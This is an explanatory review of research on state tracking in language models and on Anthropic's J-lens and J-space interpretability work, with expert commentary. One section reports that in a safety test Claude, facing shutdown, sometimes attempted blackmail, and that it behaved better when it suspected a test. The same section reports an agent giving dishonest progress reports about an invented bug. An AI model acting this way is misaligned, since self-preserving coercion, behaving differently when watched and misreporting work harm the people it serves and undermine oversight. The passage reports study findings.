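In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained models on a task closer to everyday text than permutations of five objects, without training them for it. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists changes, such as putting a watch into Box 1, removing a jar from Box 2 or moving an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to complete the sentence. They used Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, and did most of their analysis on CodeLlama.

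If the model kept an up-to-date inventory, a probe at the last word should identify which box each object is in. For objects mentioned in the text, such probes were right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box named at the end were right almost 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. The researchers also checked whether the earlier contents of that box appeared in earlier layers, as they would if the model applied the changes one after another, but found no such order.

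Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant changes from the text, in parallel, only after it identifies which box matters. A linear probe could miss an inventory stored in a more complicated form. But the researchers also studied how the model handles removals, which led them to predict specific mistakes.

When the model reads that someone has removed the jar from Box 2, it marks the jar as removed at the word "jar". This mark makes the model less likely to name the jar later, whichever box it is asked about. This causes no errors in the original test, where each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 examples each of three kinds of text in which such a general mark should cause errors. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

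| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The first is removed. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is removed from Box 1 and put into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The researchers then erased the mark at the object's name, in one layer at a time. At the best layer, the missing object reappeared in 59–74% of failures on the first two kinds of text. For the peach, this worked in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures and 50% of Llama's, probably because the model also has to register that the peach went back in after it came out.

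This is strong evidence that the models store something while they read and use it when they answer. But the mark is a very modest kind of memory, because it holds little more than the word "remove" already conveys, and the model attaches it to the text instead of using it to update a record of what the boxes contain.

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from those of Li and colleagues because the text names every object, so the model can look up what it needs at the end. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) offers a useful way to compare such tasks. This benchmark study distinguishes four kinds of change to a variable:

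| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| A value set once | x is 4 |
| A value that can be replaced | x was 4 and is now 2 |
| A value that depends on its own previous value | x increases by 3 |
| Values exchanged between variables | x and y swap |

When a new value replaces the old one, the model only has to find the latest mention. Many statements about an object's location work this way. When two variables swap values, the latest mention isn't enough, because the result depends on what each variable held before.

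This may explain why models do so well with stories. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested models and 48 people on short stories about characters carrying objects from place to place. People answered 75% of the open questions correctly and did worse when there were more objects and moves. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right, even with four objects in four places. But an object's final location depends mainly on its last move, so a model can find it without reconstructing the earlier ones. High accuracy on such stories is therefore weak evidence that models keep a continuously updated record.

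### Keeping score without writing anything down

A running score is harder to look up because it depends on every change. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can track one. In one example, Leo has 15 points, James 18 and Carol 15. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2, then 3 more. The model must reply with only the number of points Leo has now, which is 12. A limit of 16 output tokens leaves little room for written steps.

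The researchers tested 18 models, from very small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with no reasoning mode. The models correctly answered 84.9% of questions with a single change, but 31.7% of the main set of 60 questions, which had three, five or seven changes. GPT-5.2 did best, with 56 right. The next table gives the combined results by length and condition.

| Condition | Correct answers |
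|---|---|
| One change | 84.9% |
| Three changes | 44.4% |
| Three to seven changes | 31.7% |
| 100 changes | 0.8% |
| Three to seven changes, with written steps | 88.0% |

With 50 or more changes, no model answered more than 2 of 20 questions correctly. Most wrong answers at 100 changes were properly formatted numbers, so formatting errors don't explain the collapse in accuracy at that length.

The overall score for the main set is less reliable, because some models ignored the instruction, started to explain, and ran out of tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this on all 60 questions and scored zero. When it was allowed 512 tokens and graded on the last number in its reply, it got all 60 right. But excluding the four models that were cut off on most questions raises the average only to about 39%, so the token limit doesn't explain most of the difficulty.

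The complexity limit on five objects can't explain these failures either. The order of the changes doesn't affect Leo's final score, so a model could add up all the gains and losses in parallel. Such long sums are within TC⁰. As with multiplication, the architecture allows a solution, but training has apparently not produced it.

A control test suggests that some models have trouble separating one person's score from another's. The researchers redirected all the score changes to people the question didn't ask about, so the correct answer was the starting score. When asked about one person, nine open models gave 95 answers in the required format, and 86 of those answers were wrong. Llama-3.3-70B answered 53 of 60 questions correctly across all versions of the control, but only 4 of 60 when the changes did affect the people in question.

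Hou and colleagues also point out that final answers can't show whether a model maintained a running score or recomputed it at the end. The whole series remains in the context, even though the prompt tells the model it can't look back. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because they could come from faulty arithmetic.

### Very long series and written reasoning

When models can write out their reasoning, they can write down the updated situation after every change. Lee tested this with documents in which five people repeatedly swap rooms. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents with 1,000 swaps each, while four other models solved none. Sonnet typically wrote about 28,000 tokens of reasoning per document, or about 28 per swap.

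Lee then asked models only to list the swaps, and had an ordinary program apply them. With this method, all seven models tested at every length solved every document. Four of these models had failed at least once on their own with 1,000 swaps. Those four could read each swap correctly, so their earlier failures came from combining the swaps. The contrast is clear, although the samples are small and one of the five long documents happened to end with everyone back in their original room.

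Even models that can reason in writing eventually lose track. The benchmark study tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on series of up to 64,000 changes. The models did well when new values only replaced old ones, but when values depended on their own previous value or swapped places, accuracy fell to chance at some point between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

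## Claude's J-space: unspoken concepts that carry reasoning

Most of the evidence so far about what models store comes from small networks or models with public weights, because outside researchers can't inspect Claude's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers can, and in July 2026 they described a set of internal states that carry unspoken concepts from one step of Claude's reasoning to the next.

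Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had already found examples of unspoken concepts by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model in the Claude family, arrived at individual answers. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas on the way to "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". When the model wrote rhyming verse, candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the next line. But the researchers had to map the model's computation separately for each prompt.

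In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the concepts that an internal state makes Claude ready to put into words, whatever the prompt. They call the set of states built from such concepts the J-space, and report that Claude reasons with it even when it never puts the concepts into words.

Anthropic published this research on its own models in Transformer Circuits Thread, its outlet for such work, and not in a peer-reviewed journal. It invited outside experts to comment, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned the team while it was still revising the paper, and some of the experiments below date from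 after their first draft. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently repeated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic also released its code and prompts, but outsiders can't rerun the experiments on Claude itself. The commentary also covers the wider debate over whether the J-space resembles the "global workspace" of some theories of consciousness.

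### How the J-lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a slight change to the residual stream at one layer and position affects what the model is likely to say at that position or later.

A small change to an earlier layer's vector has a roughly proportional effect on the final layer's vector. A matrix called the Jacobian contains all the proportions. Each entry gives how much one number in the final vector changes per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector.

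A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two kinds of effect. Imagine a state that represents a spider. In a question about legs, strengthening it makes "8" more likely, and in a question about prey it might make "fly" more likely. In both cases it may also make the model slightly more likely to say "spider" at some point. If one averages over many different texts, the effects that depend on a particular question largely cancel, and the general tendency to say "spider" remains. The J-lens therefore uses the average

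Jₗ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t) ]

where hₗ(t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one (t′ ≥ t). E stands for the average over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. This gives one matrix for each layer, which the researchers compute once and can then apply to any prompt.

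To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and convert the result into token scores with the model's own output matrix, W:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts.

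Each row of WJₗ is the J-lens vector of one token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare language and vision models, describes this vector as the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest, on average over contexts.

The logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used on DeepSeek V3, is the same formula without Jₗ. It works fairly well in late layers but often fails in earlier ones, which represent concepts in a different form. On a question about the planet Mars whose answer is "red", the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but in earlier layers it shows only fragments such as "vah".

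Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens found the concepts more reliably in every set, by a modest margin on two-step questions and a large one on planned rhymes and spelling mistakes. It beat the logit lens even when averaged over only ten prompts. They also tested the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. It predicts the next token best, but because of this it tends to show the answer throughout the layers and miss the steps before it.

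### From a list of words to the J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can add up to almost any state. To define a more selective set, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time and only positive amounts of each. A state x is in the J-space if

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

for some choice of k J-lens vectors. They usually set k no higher than 25, and *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) has since adopted the same limit. A search procedure splits any state into an approximate J-space part and a remainder.

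The J-space is therefore a format for some of the residual stream's contents, not a component of the network. Those contents take the form of words the model might say, although the network's designers didn't specify that they would.

Most of the experiments exchange one concept for another. To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers measure how much of each J-lens vector a state contains, swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. If a state has 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it ends up with 1 and 5. In symbols,

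h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where the columns of V are the two J-lens vectors, c holds the two amounts, and σ exchanges them. The researchers ran most tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They number the layers from 0 to 100, so that layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network.

### Reporting and controlling unspoken concepts

The experiments cover five properties that researchers commonly attribute to conscious thoughts in people. A person can report such a thought, control it deliberately, reason with it and use it for many purposes, and most of the brain's processing happens without it.

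To test the first property, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" topped the J-lens list, and the model answered "Soccer". After they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at all positions, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this in 14 categories with replacements that weren't among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap brought the replacement into the top five in 88% of trials.

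This alone is unsurprising, because the method selects directions for their effect on what the model says. Another experiment separated storing a concept from saying it. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while it read this message. The model named lightning when its reply reached the point of naming the thought, but the vector did not make it mention lightning earlier. Across 100 concepts, it named the right one in most trials.

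The concept was available at earlier positions and affected the answer at a later one. This meets two of the three functional criteria for working memory, since the model held the information and used it, but the researchers had supplied it. Certain attention heads seem to carry the information between positions. When the team switched off the 1% of heads most specialised in passing on J-space content, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off equal numbers of random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

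To test deliberate control, the researchers asked the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" at the top in several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. The copied sentence contained no trace of either task. Without instructions to think about them, the target concepts almost never appeared.

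A follow-up test suggests that this control is less deliberate than it looked. For both fruit and arithmetic, mentioning the target without any instruction put it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the target put it there about as often as mentioning it. Only instructions that called the target irrelevant made it clearly less frequent. Claude can therefore keep a concept out to some extent, but much of its apparent ability to hold one in may be a reaction to having just read the word.

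There is better evidence that instructions affect the J-space more than other representations. The researchers asked the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python, and ran similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts for each. The J-lens reading for the imagined property rose by several standard deviations. A probe for the same property, with its J-space part removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its normal value, whereas text that actually had the property moved this probe by three to six standard deviations. The instruction to think of Python was thus represented in the J-space, while the model continued to process the code as JavaScript.

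### Swapping a step in the middle of reasoning

The clearest example for working memory is a two-step question. The prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". The answer takes two steps, first identifying the animal and then recalling its number of legs. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions a spider, but the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers.

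If later layers use this concept to find the number of legs, replacing it with another animal should change the answer to that animal's number. The researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" without changing the question's text, and the model answered "6".

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fits the replacement in 54% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. General damage to the network would rarely produce these exact answers.

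However, the vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap could be changing the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, such as "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, so the model evidently uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

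Claude might also represent the spider outside the J-space. To find out, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without the J-lens. They averaged the activity over different prompts that imply the concept, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. Then they split the result into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each separately. They did the same with the items in the naming test. The table gives the success rates for Sonnet 4.5.

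| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, a swap succeeded if the replacement reached the top five, while in the two-step questions the new answer had to come first. The J-space part accounts for only 6–7% of the variance in the first test and about 10–15% in the second, but it produces most of the effect. In the last row, the researchers kept later layers from putting the swapped concept back into the J-space. This removed most of the remainder's effect, so the remainder had been acting mainly through the J-space. These results are good evidence that Claude's later steps depend on the concept in its J-space form.

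The J-lens also shows the rhyme planning reported in 2025. After a line ending in "night", it showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model ended that line with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model had been using the planned word to choose what came before it.

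To study calculation, the team used the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Opus 4.5, all the intermediate values became easier to read in the early middle layers, but 21 reached the top of the lens's list around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only near the end. Changing 21 affected the answer most around layer 71, and changing 42 did so around layer 79, matching the order in the lens. One would expect this order given the limits on serial depth.

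In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers swapped these intermediate results and one of the operations. Each swap leaves a different part of the calculation remaining, so each should lead to a different answer.

| Swap | Calculation still to do | Model's new answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The first two swaps insert the same number and produce different answers, which means the network uses 21 and 42 as inputs to later steps. The transplants between DeepSeek V3's filler positions couldn't show this. However, the demonstration in Claude uses a single expression, and not every step goes through the J-space. Swapping 4 or 17 for another number hardly changed the answer, so the model must do the first addition elsewhere and put only the result in the J-space.

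### One concept, several uses

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one J-space concept can serve several purposes. They gave Claude sentences about France to complete and replaced the J-space concept "France" with "China" in the same way each time. Claude's answer for the capital changed from Paris to Beijing, the language from French to Chinese, and the continent from Europe to Asia. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that the currency became the yuan.

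The swap shows that the operations for finding a capital, a language and a continent can all read the country in the same form. This is the more important part of Anthropic's claim, because a model that stores intermediate results in a common form doesn't need a separate mechanism for every combination of steps. Anthropic goes a little too far in arguing that the swap could have changed at most one answer if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. The researchers made the swap at every position and across a band of layers, so it would have changed several copies if they all used the same J-lens vector.

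The France example is one of the most successful. The full test consisted of 192 swaps across four categories, with four kinds of question in each. The predicted answer came first in 76 swaps, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, compared with 34 of 96 for months and animals combined and none of the 48 between number words.

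The failures mostly involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space to begin with. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it, but in a form that doesn't match the vectors for number words. The swaps of 21 and 42 in the longer calculation worked, so swaps don't fail in all arithmetic.

### Tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't

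Claude can use the same piece of information with or without the J-space, depending on the task. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was clear from the text, and swapped the name of that language in the J-space for another. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

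"Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks. So, as with probes, a concept can be readable there without the model using it for the task.

In another experiment, a character count entered the J-space only when the model needed it to answer a question. The researchers used 11 passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a passage, the model must keep track of the line's character count to break it at the right place. It did this well, but the count didn't appear in the J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the count appeared at more positions, and the swap changed the answer from F to S.

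The researchers then suppressed the J-space more generally. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers. They spared the tokens among the model's ten likeliest next outputs, so that a drop in performance wouldn't simply reflect a loss of the answer. The wider the band of layers, the heavier the suppression. They compared performance on 14 tasks:

- Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding answers in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether sentences were acceptable, and picking the odd one out.
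- It fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on two-step questions, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. On two-step questions, heavy suppression brought it close to zero.

The trivia result complicates Anthropic's statement that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts. Claude could still recognise a fact among several options but often failed to produce one without them. Most ordinary text prediction was affected much less than the two-step questions. The model stayed fluent, but it gave generic continuations more often when the right word depended on something it had to infer from context.

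The most direct comparison with written reasoning comes from school mathematics problems, where suppression did much less harm when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because intermediate results on the page don't have to be in the J-space. This explanation fits their other findings, but writing out a solution may also give the model more chances to recover from an error.

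The researchers also asked several Claude models to describe their experiences. When they suppressed part of the J-space, the descriptions stayed coherent but used fewer words about sensations and feelings. The same happened when the models described what another person might be feeling, so the J-space supports language about sensations and feelings in general, not only Claude's descriptions of itself.

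### Layers and capacity

The J-space works this way only in the middle of the network, from about layer 38 to layer 92. In earlier layers the lists of words are mostly noise, and in later layers they show the token the model is about to write. In the middle layers, the same concept tends to stay in the list over several neighbouring positions.

One experiment supports the lower boundary without relying on the J-lens, by showing that Claude's processing changes around that depth. The researchers mixed the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions and placed the mixture in ordinary sentences, such as one about where somebody's sister wants to travel. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the internal state shifted gradually with the proportions. From about layer 38, it was usually close to one country or the other, even when the input was almost evenly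 mixed.

The layers within this range also have different roles. The researchers wrote 63 prompts that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. When they removed "France" from the earlier layers, Claude could still say which country the text described. But when they asked for a country the text did not describe, Claude wrongly answered "France" about five times as often as it did without the removal. It apparently needed the early representation to avoid the word. Removing "France" from the later layers made Claude less likely to say it in response to either question.

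At a typical position in the middle range, about 25 J-lens vectors are active. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, they account for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. Most of what the network represents is therefore outside the J-space.

Anthropic describes the capacity as a few dozen concepts, but many of the active words are variations on one idea. After Claude read "shark" in a list, its J-space contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". To measure how many separate concepts the J-space can hold, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which were among the top 25 J-lens words at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. The number didn't rise as the list got longer.

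When all the words belonged to one category, the J-space held nearly the whole list after Claude had read a few items, including words it hadn't read yet. The J-space was representing the category rather than recording the list. When the category changed from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared after a single colour. So the capacity for unrelated items is far below 25.

Claude can also work on two things while copying a sentence, but the two tasks interfere if one is a calculation. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same position about as often as expected by chance. A concept and the answer to an arithmetic problem rarely appeared at the same position. When one was present, the other was there 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. The answer appeared at some position in the copied sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the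 model had only the calculation to do.

### Unspoken judgements and how training changes them

The J-lens also finds concepts other than the steps of a puzzle. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional". To see whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials with these vectors in place and in 13 of 180 without them. The model was therefore acting partly on a judgement about its situation that it had formed while reading, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most trials without the vectors.

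Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a base model, which had learned only to predict text, so pretraining is enough to produce it. Training the model to act as an assistant changed what the J-space contained. In one prompt, a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. The trained assistant had "dangerous" and "WARNING" in its J-space while it was still processing the message, whereas the base model had only words such as "pain".

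If Claude reasons with words it could say, training it to say different things when asked might also change its reasoning when it isn't asked. To test this, the researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In 27 cases where an agent had invented a software bug, the trained model was more willing to admit this in its progress report, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection brought the score back up to 0.22, but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. On a second test of deception, removing such vectors reversed less of the improvement and also made the untrained model worse, so the J-space probably explains only part of that gain.

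### Limits of the lens

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts whose names are a single token. It shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. As a partial remedy, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for about 12,700 common words from the model's activity just before each word would occur. When they used vectors of this kind to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model's answer to a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. But this method sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps in between.

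The unreadable early layers may hold only low-level information about the text, which the model has to process before concepts can form. Or they may hold concepts in a form the J-lens can't read, because its averages become less accurate farther from the output. The test with mixed countries shows that something changes at layer 38, but it can't rule out an earlier workspace that the lens misses.

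Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to the researchers. A list also doesn't show how its concepts are related. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can't tell which belong together. When the team used J-lens vectors to map the calculation that leads to 49, most of the influence on the answer passed through parts of the activity that they couldn't name with those vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore regard both the J-lens and the J-space as approximations to whatever structure the model uses.

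The researchers don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they can't reliably predict which tasks will need it. They call tasks that don't need it "automatic", and suggest that this could even serve as the definition of an automatic task. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, so testing it requires a separate way to identify automatic tasks.

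## Does the J-space amount to a working memory?

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes Claude's answer about the number of legs, so later layers evidently use a concept that earlier layers computed. The swaps are weaker evidence that Claude holds the concept in between, which working memory also requires. Anthropic also claims that the J-space works like the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain. Most of the published criticism addresses this larger claim, but much of it is also relevant to working memory.

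### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. On his account, the brain consists largely of specialised processors for tasks such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly independently. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace and is broadcast to all the processors, so that a person can talk about it, reason with it or act on it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on neurons with long-range connections, which amplify the selected information and keep it active. In their theory, becoming conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace. Because the workspace keeps information active, it does much of what psychologists expect of a working memory.

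### What Dehaene and Naccache accept and dispute

Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, accept most of the comparison. They agree that Claude can report what is in the J-space and use the same concept from it for different tasks, that many parts of the network read from and write to the J-space, and that routine processing mostly bypasses it. They are especially impressed that this division arose in training without being built into the architecture.

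Dehaene and Naccache also stress several differences between the J-space and the brain. When a stimulus becomes conscious, brain activity surges suddenly after about a quarter of a second, sustains itself and spreads widely, whereas a stimulus just below the threshold causes only a brief local response. They call this surge ignition, and the draft they first read did not show that concepts enter the J-space in the same all-or-none way. They also thought 25 concepts was a lot, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four items.

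In response, Anthropic added several experiments, including tests with mixed countries, long word lists and a calculation done while copying a sentence. The word-list experiments lowered the estimate to well below 25 separate ideas. Dehaene and Naccache now see signs of a system with limited capacity, but still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated.

Of the differences Dehaene and Naccache describe between the brain and a transformer, recurrence matters most for memory. The brain keeps information active by sending signals around loops, while a transformer's forward pass only goes up through the layers. They say the transformer partly makes up for this because successive layers can carry out successive steps and each token it writes becomes input for the next pass.

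The missing loops weaken the comparison with the brain more than the claim that the J-space amounts to a working memory. A brain needs loops to sustain neural activity, which otherwise fades. Entries in the key-value cache persist, so later positions can look up a concept without it being refreshed. But Claude can't update an entry, so it has to compute a new version at a later position.

### Holding a concept over a gap

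Dehaene and Naccache proposed a direct test of whether a system can hold information, based on experiments in which a person or animal learns that one signal predicts another. This learning can happen without awareness if the signals overlap. According to their theory, it requires awareness if a second or two separates them, because something has to keep the first signal active until the second arrives.

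Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested an equivalent for Claude, using sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at completing sequences with longer gaps, but not at completing those with no gap. Dehaene and Naccache call this very promising, but they give no figures.

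Even with good figures, the result would be ambiguous. In the original experiments, the first signal is gone by the time the second arrives, whereas "violin" is still in Claude's context. Claude might carry the word in the J-space through the unrelated words, or it might look back at the word at the end and need the J-space only to connect it with "river". Removing the J-space only at the unrelated words would help distinguish these possibilities.

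In his commentary, Neel Nanda points to better evidence of holding information for later use, in an example from Anthropic's paper where Claude has to choose between A and B. Claude must register whether something is happy or sad and infer from this whether to repeat or switch. The J-lens shows "repeat" or "switch" at the full stop that ends the user's message, and the choice between A and B depends on that representation. Nanda sees no good reason for the representation to be there if Claude is only predicting the next token. This is a single example, but in it Claude works out an intermediate result at one position and uses it at a later one, which is what working memory requires.

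### One store or many

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, wrote the remaining invited commentary. They find strong evidence that Claude has a set of representations available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a unified stream, with common rules for what enters it and common mechanisms for using it. Claude might, for instance, have some representations for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little influence on each other. A full global workspace would also need specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast, and Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't shown that Claude has them.

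Working memory in the functional sense doesn't require a unified stream. If Claude works out 21, holds it and doubles it, it has used a working memory, even if it plans rhymes by a separate mechanism. But whether the mechanisms are separate matters for whether Claude has one general store or several narrow ones. As evidence for a general store, Butlin and colleagues cite the J-space's limited capacity, the influence of its earlier contents on later ones, and the attention heads that specialise in passing its contents on. However, Anthropic scored those heads by their average performance, so each head may carry only some of the concepts.

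Butlin and colleagues suspect that the J-space approximates only part of whatever Claude really uses, because the J-lens has vectors for tokens and not for concepts. The true capacity could be lower than the number of active vectors, because several vectors, such as those for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", can stand for one concept. It could also be higher, because some concepts have no vector.

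### Nanda's assessment

Nanda is convinced that Claude has a "cognitive space" that serves as a working memory for intermediate results during a forward pass, and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. He takes no strong view on the comparison with a global workspace.

He had expected something like this. The natural way to calculate (3 + 4) × 2 involves a 7, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Since the residual stream is the only connection between layers, the 7 has to be represented there. If many parts of the network can produce a concept and many can use it, it is also efficient for them to share one direction for it in each layer. For example, models look up facts about Michael Jordan when they process "Jordan", before the text shows whether his sport or his city will be needed. The model then retrieves "basketball" at a later position if the text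 calls for it. A concept that only one part of the network ever uses wouldn't need a shared form, and the J-lens might miss it.

This reasoning makes a working memory plausible but doesn't establish one, because a network can divide up a calculation in unexpected ways. Nanda was persuaded mainly by the swaps, though he considered another explanation for their results. When Claude names the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a vague "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city, without working out "France" as a separate step. Swapping "France" would then be little different from swapping "Paris". But in the layers where Claude apparently uses the intermediate concept, swapping that concept was much more effective than swapping the answer, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude.

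### The replication on Qwen

Nanda repeated several of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They computed the J-lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000, which should make little difference, since Anthropic had found that 10 were almost as good. They had to write new test questions to suit the model.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
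| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Thinking of a concept while copying a sentence | Moderate success |
| Concepts in different languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Spelling mistakes | Replicated |
| Associations | Poor scores, though relevant words ranked much higher on inspection |
| Two-step questions | Swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
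| Planned rhymes | Not replicated |
| Arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda regards the core claims as replicated, which is fair for the general finding that the J-lens reads meaningful concepts and that some of them affect the output. But the experiments in the last three rows matter most for working memory, and none of them confirms it. The "Frenchness" explanation that Nanda rejects for Claude fits Qwen's results on the two-step questions quite well.

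He suggests that the questions were too easy, with closely related pairs such as France and Paris, and that the other two failures may come from experimental mistakes or the model's weaker abilities. These explanations are reasonable, and the failures don't contradict the results on Claude. But the failures do mean that the best evidence for a working memory in the J-space still comes only from Anthropic.

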